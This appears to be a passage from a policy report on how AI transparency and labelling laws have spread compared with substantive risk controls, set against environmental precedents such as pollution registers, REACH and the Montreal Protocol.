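The duty to reduce risks appears in all five texts, but the later ones set no standard for how well a developer must do it. Under SB 1047, a developer's plan had to contain protections that would satisfy a duty of reasonable care if they worked, and it had to be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. In judging reasonable care, a court could have considered whether the plan was worse than those of developers with comparable models. The first New York version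 required "reasonable protections" that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm. SB 53, in AGORA's copy, holds developers only to the mitigations they themselves describe.

Suppose a developer's plan relies on a single filter that its own testers easily bypass. Under either of the earlier texts, the attorney general could have argued that the plan was inadequate even if the company followed it. Under the three current laws, the attorney general generally can't make that argument against a company that follows its plan.

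Legislators did copy a form of mitigation duty, but first they removed the part that allowed a court to decide how much mitigation is enough. The copying is therefore only weak evidence that substantive rules can spread as well as disclosure rules.

### What recurs in nine frameworks

CSIS compared nine documents: the California, New York and Illinois laws; SB 1047; two pending state bills; the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models; the Seoul commitments, which leading AI companies made in May 2024; and Anthropic's proposal for legislation. All nine include risk assessment, risk mitigation and a safety framework that developers publish, at least in redacted form. All but Anthropic's proposal also include security measures, such as protecting a model's parameters from theft. Only the Seoul commitments and New York's amended RAISE Act lack whistleblower protections.

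Only three of the nine frameworks are enacted state laws. The others are a vetoed bill, two bills that had not passed, a voluntary code, a set of voluntary promises and one company's proposal. The comparison is good evidence that people who draft AI rules now agree on a list of topics, but weaker evidence that legislatures will enact rules on those topics.

Massachusetts's S. 2630 nearly copies SB 53. It has the same revenue threshold and 15-day reporting period, and it leaves outside evaluation optional. Michigan's H.B. 4668 is less similar. It would cover developers that had spent over $5 million on a model's computation and over $100 million on models in the previous year. It would require audits but let developers decide whether and how to report incidents.

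Neither bill had passed by June 2026, when CSIS's analysis ends. CSIS described Michigan's bill as far from approval. AEI's October 2026 report on enacted frontier laws covers only California, New York and Illinois.

CSIS found the shutdown duty only in SB 1047. Even the legislators negotiating the EU's AI Act never seriously considered mandatory shutdown powers or duties on computing providers. Experts told CSIS that committed European supporters of AI safety would have found SB 1047 too burdensome at the time. The bill was defeated, but it was unusually strict. A more modest substantive rule, such as a mandatory minimum security standard, might have done better.

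Requirements that make particular people responsible have also become rarer. SB 1047 would have required the chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a compliance statement each year. Under the enacted laws, developers must describe their internal governance but can decide who is responsible for it.

CSIS doubts that this convergence is a Brussels effect. The 10²⁶ threshold in the state laws comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, and many of the same people worked on several of the texts. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, was vice-chair of another group and co-wrote the report on frontier AI policy that Newsom commissioned after his veto. The same few companies commented on nearly all of the texts. The shared wording in the state laws shows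 that New York and Illinois also copied text, but American and European rules are much less alike, and the overlap in people and companies may be enough to explain their resemblance.

### Where the European code differs

The AI Act's duties for the most capable models, which the code spells out, start at 10²⁵ training operations, regardless of the developer's revenue. Lighter duties on documentation and copyright start at 10²³. A start-up that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would face the full European duties but none under the three state laws. At 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it would also have to publish model reports and report incidents in the three states, but it would not need a safety framework until its revenue passed $500 million.

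The code also covers more kinds of harm than the state laws. The state laws cover weapons of mass destruction, models that evade control, and cyberattacks and serious crimes by models acting without meaningful oversight. The code adds large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights.

The American state laws define a reportable incident separately from catastrophic risk, and one injury is enough if it results from loss of control over a model or theft of its parameters. CSIS instead compares the American definition of catastrophic risk, which has a high casualty threshold, with the European definition of a serious incident, which can involve harm to a single person. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap. The difference is much larger for harm without physical injury. The EU definition includes serious cybersecurity breaches, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably have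 been reportable under it.

European deadlines depend on the type of harm. Companies have 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours regardless of type, which is stricter than Europe for most of the incidents they cover. The Illinois figure comes from the enacted text, although CSIS lists 15 days. All three states require notice within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

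The difference in penalties is greater. The code is voluntary and has no penalties of its own, but Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines on general-purpose model providers of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million under the Act, but at most $1 million for a first violation in any of the three states.

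No American state has copied the AI Act's free-standing duty to mitigate risks, or fines on that scale.

### How much three laws can prove

The state laws fit the claim that transparency rules spread and substantive ones do not. The current laws contain none of the provisions in the table that would have controlled the models themselves, while nearly all of the publication and reporting duties appear in all three. But the three laws are not independent evidence. Illinois started from a template that had already lost the release ban, so its legislators had no ban to remove. That leaves two decisions as evidence, in California and New York, both states with Democratic governors and large technology industries.

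The table's eleven rows are also not independent tests, because Hochul and the legislature replaced the first RAISE Act as a package. A governor who wanted a law like California's would have dropped the release ban even if it cost companies nothing. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had such a "lock-in effect" on later bills. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, New York might have matched that instead, and strict rules might have spread easily. Illinois is some evidence against pure lock-in, because it required an audit that neither of the laws it was modeled on had.

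Compliance cost does not predict every choice either. CSIS describes whistleblower protections as effective and inexpensive, yet New York left them out. Annual audits are probably among the more expensive provisions in the table, and Illinois adopted them. The enacted laws more consistently avoid giving a court or an official the power to decide that a model is too dangerous to release. Companies may have fought hardest to keep that decision for themselves and accepted some expense to do so. However, this explanation comes from looking at the results, and it does not explain why the duties on computing providers were dropped, since those were mostly record-keeping.

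More adopters would make it easier to tell these explanations apart, but a proposed federal law may limit how many there are. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would block state laws on AI development for three years. Its own frontier provisions are built around the same core duties as the state laws.

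## Have AI labelling and notice rules spread faster than risk controls across countries?

More jurisdictions have adopted labelling and notice duties than duties to control risky uses of AI, and the gap has widened since 2025. But many of the labelling laws cover only advertisements or elections. The EU, South Korea, Vietnam and Colorado each enacted both kinds of duty in a single law. The EU later postponed its risk controls, and Colorado repealed most of its own.

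### Eleven jurisdictions

The table lists jurisdictions by the date of their first labelling or notice duty. "Risk controls" here means duties to check or limit risk across many uses of AI. That column excludes bans on single practices and the EU's separate duties for the most capable models. Most of the Asian dates come from *AI-Generated Content Labeling*, an overview of 14 markets by the consultancy BowerGroupAsia.

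| Jurisdiction | Labelling or notice: enacted | Applies from | Risk controls: enacted | Apply from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2019 (audio, video); 2022 (other media); 2025 (detailed standard) | 2020; 2023; September 2025 | 2023 (filing before public launch) | August 2023 |
| Colorado | May 2024; replaced May 2026 | January 2027 | May 2024; repealed May 2026 | Never |
| EU | June 2024 | August 2026; December 2026 for marks by existing systems | June 2024 | December 2027; August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
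| Taiwan | July 2024 (online advertisements) | January 2025 | None binding | – |
| South Korea | December 2024 | January 2026 | December 2024 | January 2026 |
| Thailand | July 2025 (advertisements) | In force | Draft only | – |
| Vietnam | December 2025 | March 2026; 2027 for existing systems | December 2025 | March 2026; 2027 for existing systems |
| India | February 2026 | February 2026 | None | – |
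| Japan | July 2026 (election images and video) | March 2027 | Voluntary guidelines | – |
| Singapore | None | – | None | – |
| Australia | Plan dropped December 2025 | – | Plan dropped December 2025 | – |

Nine of the eleven jurisdictions have a labelling or notice duty in law, and four have risk controls. How far this supports the claim that transparency rules spread faster depends on what counts as adoption.

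| What counts as adoption | Labelling or notice | Risk controls |
|---|---|---|
| Any labelling or notice duty, but only risk controls across many uses | 9 | 4 |
| Only duties across many uses, on both sides | 6 | 4 |
| The same, and already applying in early December 2026 | 5 | 3 |
| Duties of any scope, on both sides | 9 | At least 7 |
| As in the top row, but only new adopters since January 2025 | 4 | 1 |

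The top row understates risk controls relative to labelling, because it counts a Thai rule on advertisements as a labelling law but does not count a Singaporean ban on election deepfakes as a risk control. If narrow rules count in both categories, Singapore's ban, India's three-hour deadline for removing some unlawful synthetic content and Colorado's new right to human review bring risk controls to at least seven. Excluding narrow rules from both categories leaves labelling ahead by only two. Labelling leads on every count, by margins that range from slight to large.

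The table also over-represents adopters, so it cannot show a typical adoption rate. Of the 14 markets BowerGroupAsia covered, about half had enacted binding rules requiring companies to label AI content, and most of the others relied on voluntary guidance. Australia's government dropped mandatory labelling along with the rest of its proposed AI guardrails, so labelling rules do not always go ahead when stricter rules are abandoned.

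### How visible labels and hidden marks work

A visible label is something a person can see or hear, such as a caption on an image or a spoken warning at the start of a recording. China also permits a small "AI" in the corner of a text, modelled on the trademark sign, and a short audio rhythm that spells "AI" in Morse code.

Software reads hidden marks. The simplest is metadata, information stored in a file alongside the picture or sound. One metadata field records how an image was made, and Meta, Apple and Google use it to identify AI images, according to IPTC's *China and Spain introduce AI-generated content labelling requirements*. Metadata is easy to add, but a screenshot removes it by creating a new file with the same picture and without the original metadata. A digital watermark, a faint pattern in the pixels or the sound itself, is harder to remove, but it takes more skill to build,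 and strong compression can still destroy it.

China's system uses both visible labels and labels in metadata, as Oxford China Policy Lab's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) explains. Suppose someone generates a realistic video of a flood. The AI company must write its name or code and a content number into the metadata, and add a visible label if the video could mislead the public. When the user uploads the video, the social media platform checks the metadata. If it contains this information, the platform tells viewers that the video is AI-generated. If not, the platform relies on the user's declaration, or on software that looks for traces of AI and marks the video as suspected AI-generated content.

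### One rule or several?

The laws differ most in whom they bind. China's covers AI companies, app stores, platforms and the people who post. South Korea's covers companies that develop AI or offer products and services using it. India put its duties into its rules for online platforms, and a platform that breaks them risks losing its protection from liability for users' posts. The EU requires providers to put machine-readable marks on what their systems generate, and requires deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, to visibly label deepfakes.

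India, South Korea and the EU also differ in what needs a visible label. India requires one on all permitted synthetic images and video, and a spoken disclosure in audio, but its rules do not cover text. South Korea lets companies use a hidden mark for ordinary output if they also give a notice that people can read or hear, but deepfakes need a label that people can perceive. The same image could therefore comply with South Korea's rules and break India's. The EU requires visible labels for deepfakes and for AI text published on matters of public interest, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026).

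Chatbot notices are a separate duty. The EU and Vietnam require companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and South Korea requires notice before anyone uses a generative AI product. A line of text on the screen can be enough, and companies don't need to trace a file across the internet.

The table shows several related rules with a common aim, which is weak evidence that governments copied one another. India, for example, regulates platforms much as China does, but that alone does not show that Indian officials copied China's rules.

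The evidence of copying is much stronger for Vietnam. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* says Vietnam's law took many of its concepts from the EU's AI Act. The official translation, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), shows that the law divides duties as the EU's Act does, with providers marking content and deployers labelling it.

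But Vietnam copied risk controls as well as labels. Its law requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data and make human intervention possible. A high-risk system must pass an assessment before it goes into service. An outside body must assess the types of system on a list that the prime minister issues, and providers of other high-risk systems may assess their own.

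In Vietnam, the clearest case of copying in the table, risk controls spread as fast as labelling rules. Vietnam is not a candidate for EU membership, so no accession process required it to adopt the strict rules along with the mild ones. Its risk controls have applied to new systems since March 2026, 21 months before the EU's are due to start. Existing systems have 12 months longer, or 18 in health care, education and finance, according to Viet Law's *Official Vietnam launches first AI Law 2025 No. 134/2025*.

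### The EU's two timetables

The EU allows the closest comparison, because its legislators reconsidered transparency duties and risk controls at the same time. In July 2026 they amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It delayed duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. It also delayed duties for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2028.

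Most transparency duties still apply from 2 August 2026. The exception is the duty to put machine-readable marks on AI output, which was delayed by four months, and only for systems already on the market. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms that the duties for chatbots and deepfakes were not deferred.

The EU's treatment of existing systems widens the gap between labelling rules and risk controls. High-risk systems on the market before December 2027 fall under the new duties only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 and never changes it could avoid the duties permanently, unless public authorities use the tool. By contrast, an image generator launched in 2025 has had to mark its output since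 2 December 2026.

The official reason for the long delay is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but leaves much of the detail to standards bodies. A company that follows an approved standard is presumed to comply with the law. Without a standard, it has to work out for itself how accurate its system must be, and may have to redo the work later.

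The explanations based on cost and on missing standards overlap, because the EU itself argued that compliance would be much more expensive without the standards. The disagreement is over whether legislators would have kept the original date if the standards had been ready.

The European Commission first proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards and other support, according to a summary on the EU parliamentary database IPEX. The law firm Orrick thinks problems with standards contributed to the delay. The final law set fixed dates instead, which gives companies certainty but means the duties will not start earlier if the standards are ready early.

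But the transparency duties went ahead with little guidance too. The Commission published its labelling code on 10 June 2026, less than two months before the duties began. The code is voluntary, and following it gives no presumption of compliance. Legislators seem to have accepted this because a labelling mistake is easier to fix than a mistake in a medical device's design.

Other changes in the Omnibus had little to do with standards. Companies once had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they only have to take measures to help staff learn about it. The stated reasons included the burden on smaller companies. Legislators also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so fewer products count as high-risk.

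On balance, compliance cost explains the EU timetable better than missing standards alone. The delays roughly increase with cost, from none for notices to four months for marks and a year or more for risk controls. However, the postponed chapter also contains disclosure duties, such as giving instructions to organisations that use a high-risk system, and these were delayed too. Cost also does not explain everything, since the same amendments added two bans that took effect in under five months. If missing standards were the main obstacle, legislators should not need another delay once the standards are available.

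### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado's risk controls did worse, although they faced no comparable wait for standards. The state's 2024 AI Act required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination (unlawful unequal treatment by automated systems) in decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the start date slipped from February to June 2026. The legislature then replaced the law before it took effect.

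Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) attributes the repeal to industry pressure and a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI. Governor Jared Polis had also complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the original act. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, the risk management programmes and the impact assessments. From January 2027, unless the lawsuit delays the law, companies must tell people when an automated system will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it.

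Two details complicate the explanation that a cheap rule survived and a costly one did not. Legislators also dropped a transparency rule, the duty to notify the attorney general about high-risk systems. And they gave people who receive an adverse decision a right to human review where that is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the result, and may not simply defer to the software. This review requirement is a conduct duty that could cost a large employer or lender far more than a notice.

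South Korea treated the two kinds of duty alike. Its AI Basic Act requires notices and labels, and it also requires risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" AI. Systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations may face further duties to assess and reduce risk, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. All these duties took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government has generally deferred investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious social harm. The science ministry wanted an effect "identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*. Even after the deferral ends, the maximum fine will be 30 million won, about $20,000.

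The Korean law's coverage is also unclear. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports a lawyer's warning about banks that build their own AI to assess loans. Such a bank could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so owes applicants neither a notice nor the high-impact safeguards. South Korea counts as an adopter in both columns of the table, but for now it is a weak example of either kind of rule. Low penalties and a long grace period may have helped make the strict duties acceptable.

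### What happened to labels in China

China has the longest record of mandatory labelling, and its regulators worked to keep the cost down. According to Yu Yonghe, who heads a technology bureau at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), officials chose metadata over watermarks because smaller platforms might struggle with watermarking. They also required the hidden label to record only the last platform that distributed a file, since a full history would cost more to store and process. Yu's article is translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*. Labelling is cheap partly because regulators designed it that way, so transparency rules are not necessarily cheap.

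By Yu's count, major AI services had labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content within four months, and social media platforms had added notices to more than 220 million. In an official survey one month after the rules took effect, 76.4% of respondents had noticed more labels and 60% thought the labels worked as a warning. These figures show that large companies responded quickly, but not what share of AI content on social media carries a label, which matters more for whether people are deceived.

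In June 2026, after repeated enforcement campaigns, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab still found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on WeChat and Rednote, two large Chinese platforms. One campaign removed 960,000 pieces of problematic content in two months, though not all of it was unlabelled AI material. Chinese users upload more than 130 million videos a day.

Detection software misses some AI content and wrongly flags some human work. Commercial detectors that recognised 91% of fully AI-generated images recognised only 55% of real images that AI had partly changed. Platforms have flagged human work as AI so often that some artists livestream themselves drawing to prove that they made it. No binding standard sets how accurate detection must be, and it is unclear whether platforms have to detect AI content at all. The Oxford China Policy Lab describes detection as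 a duty, while Yu wrote that the system does not make it mandatory.

Companies and users both have reasons to avoid labels. ByteDance's image and video service Dreamina puts visible watermarks on free users' content but lets paying users go without them. Chinese law allows this if the company keeps records and leaves the hidden label in place. Users can easily strip out the hidden label, and online sellers offer tools to remove the visible watermarks.

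The state does punish some violations. In April 2026 the CAC announced penalties against three platforms for failing to label AI content properly, and a wider campaign removed more than 14,000 AI products for various breaches. But experience so far suggests that labelling rules take far more resources to enforce well than to adopt. If later adopters take enforcement into account, they will see less of a resource advantage in labels over risk controls.

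China's rules have also done little to change what its companies do abroad. ByteDance's video generator Seedance 2.0, which it offers to users overseas, adds no watermark by default. This is unsurprising, because companies can limit their compliance with such a duty to a single market. People in China can still reach the service through a virtual private network and post its unmarked videos at home.

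## What spread in environmental and chemicals regulation?

Environmental law has a much longer record than AI law, and only part of that record fits the idea that mild rules spread faster than strict ones. In the 1990s, industrial countries adopted eco-labels and access-to-information laws much faster than energy taxes. But every member of the United Nations has joined a treaty phasing out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, while only about 50 countries have or are building a public register of industrial pollution.

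### Four policies in the same countries

*The Diffusion of New Environmental Policy Instruments* (Tews, Busch and Jörgens, 2002) makes the most direct comparison. It records when the mostly wealthy members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the countries of Central and Eastern Europe adopted four policies. It then compares the adoption curves with each policy's history, without fitting a statistical model.

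| Policy | Whom it binds | First adopters | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eco-label | Companies that choose to apply | Germany 1978, Canada 1988 | 29 countries by the end of 2000 |
| Public access to information held by authorities | Government | Sweden 1949, Finland 1951 | About 80% of the countries by 2000 |
| National environmental plan | Government | Denmark 1988, Netherlands 1989 | Within a decade, almost two-thirds of OECD members and about 80% of the more developed eastern countries |
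| Energy or carbon tax | Energy users | Finland 1990, Norway and Sweden 1991 | Nine named adopters by 2001 |

Environmental plans and energy taxes are the most useful comparison because both reached the international agenda in the late 1980s. Most governments could add a plan to their existing policies without changing much. Energy taxes had years of support from the OECD, the UN and the EU, and scientists and officials widely expected them to work, but they took money from well-organised industries that compete abroad. President Clinton's 1993 energy tax and Australia's 1994 greenhouse levy both collapsed after energy-intensive companies complained that foreign rivals would gain. Tews and colleagues concluded that a policy's own characteristics largely determine how fast it spreads.

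This supports the cost explanation only indirectly, because none of the three faster policies requires companies to do anything. Companies choose whether to apply for an eco-label, and the plans and access laws bind governments. The comparison shows that policies without duties for industry spread faster than one that taxed it, but not whether a compulsory disclosure law like California's SB 53 would spread as quickly as eco-labels or as slowly as the tax.

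The counts also include countries that had little choice. Most EU members never created their own label and instead applied the EU's 1992 regulation. Of the 25 countries that adopted access laws between 1991 and 1999, eight did so to comply with EU law. The other 17 are better evidence of diffusion, although some may have wanted the law mainly to appear respectable. Albania and Macedonia adopted access laws when their authorities had little capacity to collect the information the laws covered.

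Low cost was not enough to start the spread either. No other country copied Germany's label for ten years, and access laws spread slowly for four decades. Adoption sped up only after the EU passed its directive in 1990 and the UN's Rio conference endorsed public access in 1992.

Energy taxes, meanwhile, kept spreading despite their unfavourable features, as the same three researchers found in later work. One reason, documented in their earlier paper, is that every government that adopted an energy tax gave energy-intensive industries exemptions or rebates. In Germany the extra burden on most companies was under 1% of turnover, and in most sectors lower pension contributions more than made up for it. In 2003 the EU then set minimum energy tax rates for all its members. A costly rule can evidently spread if legislators spare the companies best able to block it, but governments then adopt a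 weaker rule under the same name.

Conventional pollution limits are stronger evidence against the idea that strict rules don't spread. Britain passed a national clean air law in 1956 and Germany a water protection law in 1957. *The Diffusion of Environmental Policy Innovations* (Kern, Jörgens and Jänicke, 2001) reports that by 2001 almost all OECD countries and most of Central and Eastern Europe had laws on both. These laws were expensive for industry and took decades to spread. Tews and colleagues suggest that countries adopt policies more readily when a problem is visible and has a standard technical solution than when the damage is slow and hidden, as with polluted groundwater. Smog is the first kind of problem, because voters can see it and factories can install filters.

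### The slow spread of pollution registers

The US Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) resembles AI transparency laws more closely, because it compels companies to disclose. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. Each year, a factory that handles enough of a listed chemical must report how much it released to air, water and land, and how much it sent away as waste. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures, but the inventory sets no limit on emissions. As The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012) explains, Congress meant neighbours, consumers and activists to put pressure on polluters, which would keep enforcement cheap and let companies choose how to respond.

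The US Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) was the pollution register that other governments studied. EPA's *TRI Around the World* calls it the first of its kind and a model for the rest, although the Netherlands has an earlier claim, with data going back to 1976, and New Jersey surveyed more than 7,000 facilities in 1978.

Other countries were slow to copy the American pollutant register. According to OECD (2023), only 14 countries had a working register in 2003, seventeen years after the American law and seven years after the OECD formally recommended registers to its members. By 2016 there were 34 among the countries that had signed up to the recommendation. Much of the increase came from a single EU regulation, under which companies first reported for 2007. At least nine national registers date from that year, eight of them in EU countries.

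The Kyiv Protocol on pollutant registers, a treaty signed in May 2003 and in force since 2009, also helped. Each party must set up a register that meets minimum standards, with yearly reports for each facility and pollutant. Any UN member may join, according to UNECE (2024), the UN commission that looks after the protocol. The OECD's 2023 count was 38 parties, most of them European. A register is now also a condition of joining the OECD or the EU, according to the OECD's *Guide to Using PRTR Data for International Analyses* (2026). New Zealand, which joined the OECD in 1973, has no register and no plans for one.

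Growth in the number of countries with pollutant registers seems to have slowed. By 2012 the EPA counted at least 50 countries with a full register or a pilot, and the OECD's 2026 figure is "over 50" with a register in place or under way. The definitions may not match exactly, but the count has risen little in fourteen years. China, India and Russia still lag behind, according to *Pollutant Release and Transfer Register and Civil Society* (Petrlík, Septiono and colleagues, 2024).

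The copies also vary a lot in how much companies must disclose. The American list has more than 800 pollutants, Japan's more than 500, Canada's more than 300, Australia's 93 and the EU's 91. Registers with shorter lists can be broader in other respects, since several countries include scattered sources such as traffic, which the American inventory leaves out. In the Czech Republic, the environment ministry proposed 122 substances in 2003, but other ministries cut the first phase to 72. An industry federation had earlier tried to remove the register from the bill altogether. The list has since grown to 97.

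Petrlík and colleagues describe obstacles in other countries that had little to do with how strict the rule was. Tajikistan lacked the money to set up a register, and Moldova's register stalled for similar reasons. In Thailand, companies worried about cost and confidential data. Publishing what companies report is cheap for a wealthy government with inspectors and databases, but much less so for a poor one.

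### Did the inventory cut pollution?

Reported chemical releases in the United States fell by 54% between 1998 and 2023, according to EPA's *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025). This figure is based on company reports, and the law does not require companies to take measurements. A plant without suitable monitoring data may make what the EPA calls "reasonable estimates", often by multiplying its output by a standard emission factor. If the plant switches to a factor 30% lower, it will report a 30% fall even though its actual emissions stay the same.

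Readings from government air monitors have not always fallen as much as the emissions companies reported. The reported figures for lead and nitric acid also gave reason for doubt because they did not follow Benford's law. Under this law, the first digit d appears with a frequency of about log₁₀(1 + 1/d) in many sets of real measurements, so about 30% of the numbers start with 1 and fewer than 5% start with 9. Invented or carelessly rounded numbers tend not to fit this pattern. The reports may have improved since. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, applied the same test to lead figures from before and after a change in regulation and found that the later figures were more accurate.

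More recently, monitors at coke works, chemical plants and other sites recorded emissions far above the companies' estimates, as Song (2025) reported for the news organisation ProPublica. The Trump administration has halted rules that would have required monitors at more than 130 plants. Emissions data can also overstate the danger. A ProPublica reporter who looked into an alarming hot spot of toxic air in Portland found that the danger shown in the EPA's data was not real.

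Even where emissions fell, publication may not have been the cause. American refineries became much cleaner after 1987, but plant-level evidence suggests that limits on non-toxic pollutants caused much of the improvement, because equipment that captures those pollutants often captures toxic ones too. The evidence on public pressure is mixed. Share prices of heavy polluters dropped when the first figures came out, but house prices near the plants hardly changed.

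Companies' responses varied. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel followed thousands of plants after the EPA lengthened the list of chemicals. Plants improved faster if they were smaller, close to their headquarters or owned by private firms. Large firms cut their total emissions but did not significantly cut the particularly harmful ones. The inventory may have encouraged this because it measures emissions by weight, so a pound of a mild irritant counts the same as a pound of a carcinogen. The public also had to wait until April 2006 to see factory-level data for 2004, according to the Transparency Policy Project.

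A stronger result comes from rules that require companies to plan their own improvements. In the 1990s, 14 US states required plants to review their production and write their own goals and procedures for reducing toxic chemicals. *Are management-based regulations effective?* compared about 31,000 plants with and without the requirement and found a measurable improvement among those subject to it. The finding is encouraging because these plans are similar to the safety frameworks in the American AI laws, but the study measured performance partly with the same self-reported releases.

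On balance the inventory probably reduced some emissions, by an amount nobody can state with confidence.

### REACH and its copies

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, adopted in December 2006, makes disclosure a condition of doing business. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance each year must register it and supply safety data before selling it, and the required tests increase with the tonnage. The European Chemicals Agency checks that the file is complete but does not have to find the substance safe before the company can sell it. For the most dangerous substances, companies also need permission for each use or face an outright restriction.

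In the terms used here, then, REACH is a substantive law built on top of a disclosure duty. Governments copied it anyway.

| Jurisdiction | Adopted | In force | Where the copy was weaker or slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | May 2013 | January 2015 | At first covered only 510 existing substances; a 2018 amendment extended it to all above a tonne, with deadlines up to 2030 |
| Taiwan | December 2013 | December 2014 | Full data for only 106 existing substances |
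| Turkey | June 2017 | December 2017 | Close copy; registration deadline moved from 2023 to stages between 2026 and 2030 |
| Great Britain | On leaving the EU | January 2021 | Close copy; deadlines moved from 2023–2027 to 2026–2030, and the government proposed another delay in 2025 |

China also revised its chemicals rules along European lines in 2010, but only for new substances.

Each of these governments had its own reason to follow. Turkey is a candidate for EU membership and shares a customs union with the EU. Britain inherited the law. South Korea acted after household humidifier disinfectants killed many people. Its threshold for new substances was initially 100 kilograms a year, stricter than the EU's, but in 2025 it raised the threshold to the EU's one tonne.

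The copies of REACH were weakened mainly by delays and narrower scope, but they kept the principle that companies must supply data before they sell. The British case helps explain the delays. Companies that paid for the original tests own the results and can charge others for using them, so firms registering in Britain would have had to buy access to data that the EU already held. The government put the cost at roughly £2 billion. Copying REACH is therefore expensive even though the science is finished, whereas an AI developer can reuse its California framework in New York.

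### A labelling standard without a deadline

Low cost and shared benefits were not enough to spread hazard labels around the world quickly. The UN's Globally Harmonized System (GHS) gives chemicals the same pictograms, warning words and safety sheets across countries. Exporters like it because they can use one label in many markets. UN experts agreed on the system in 2002, and governments set a target of applying it by 2008.

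The EU adopted its version of the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labelling of Chemicals (GHS) in 2008, and the United States adopted one for workplaces in 2012. But the UN Environment Programme found that more than 120 countries had not implemented the system in 2018. Countries that implement it can choose which parts to adopt, and the American workplace rule, for instance, omits environmental hazards. The GHS is not a binding treaty, and a country that ignores it loses no market or funding. Adopting it requires training inspectors and reclassifying chemicals.

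### Bans that nearly every country accepted

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 had all the features that the GHS lacks. It began modestly, with a plan to halve the use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and to freeze the use of some fire-extinguishing chemicals. In 1990 its members agreed to phase out these substances completely. Every UN member had joined by 2009, 22 years after the signing, while the pollution registers had reached fewer than a third of the world's countries after 40 years.

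Substitutes made the CFC ban affordable. Refrigerators still worked with a different coolant, and the companies that made CFCs could sell the replacements. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them.

The treaty also turned competition between countries into a reason to join. From 1990 members could not import CFCs from non-members, and a ban on exports to them followed. A country that stayed out could normally have won business from stricter neighbours, but under these rules its producers lost customers each time another country joined, so the pressure to join grew. Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, and wealthy countries financed a fund that covered the extra cost of converting factories there.

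Compliance could also be checked without relying on producers' reports. In 2018 scientists reported that CFC-11, a banned gas, was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. They later traced much of the excess emissions, which no company had reported, to eastern China, and emissions fell again.

The Stockholm Convention of 2001 applies the same approach to persistent organic pollutants, toxic chemicals that break down slowly and build up in living things. It covered 12 chemicals at first and 32 by August 2023, according to Petrlík and colleagues. More than 180 countries belong to it, though not the United States. These figures somewhat overstate the treaty's effect, because wealthy countries had already banned many of the first 12 chemicals, members can claim exemptions, and some may decline to be bound by later additions. DDT remains legal for malaria control, for which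 some countries lacked a good alternative.

Treaty membership is also different evidence from a series of national laws, because governments negotiated one text together and then joined it, so 190 ratifications are not 190 independent decisions. But they still rule out the strong form of the cost explanation, since they show that bans on profitable products can spread almost everywhere when staying out of the treaty costs more than joining.

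### What carries over to AI

Self-reporting has almost the same weakness in AI as in environmental regulation, because AI developers assess their own models' risks much as factories estimate their own emissions. Regulators can at least put a monitor at the factory fence. Outsiders can test an AI model once it is public, but if a company uses a model only internally, they depend on the access the company allows. The audits in Illinois's law are the nearest equivalent to a monitor, although the audited company pays for them.

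The history of registers and the GHS also suggests that the early pace of AI transparency laws may not last. Both spread first to countries with capable regulators and then slowed, and the largest increase in registers came from binding EU law. Frontier AI laws may spread more easily because they cover so few companies, but no treaty or membership condition yet pushes reluctant governments to adopt them.

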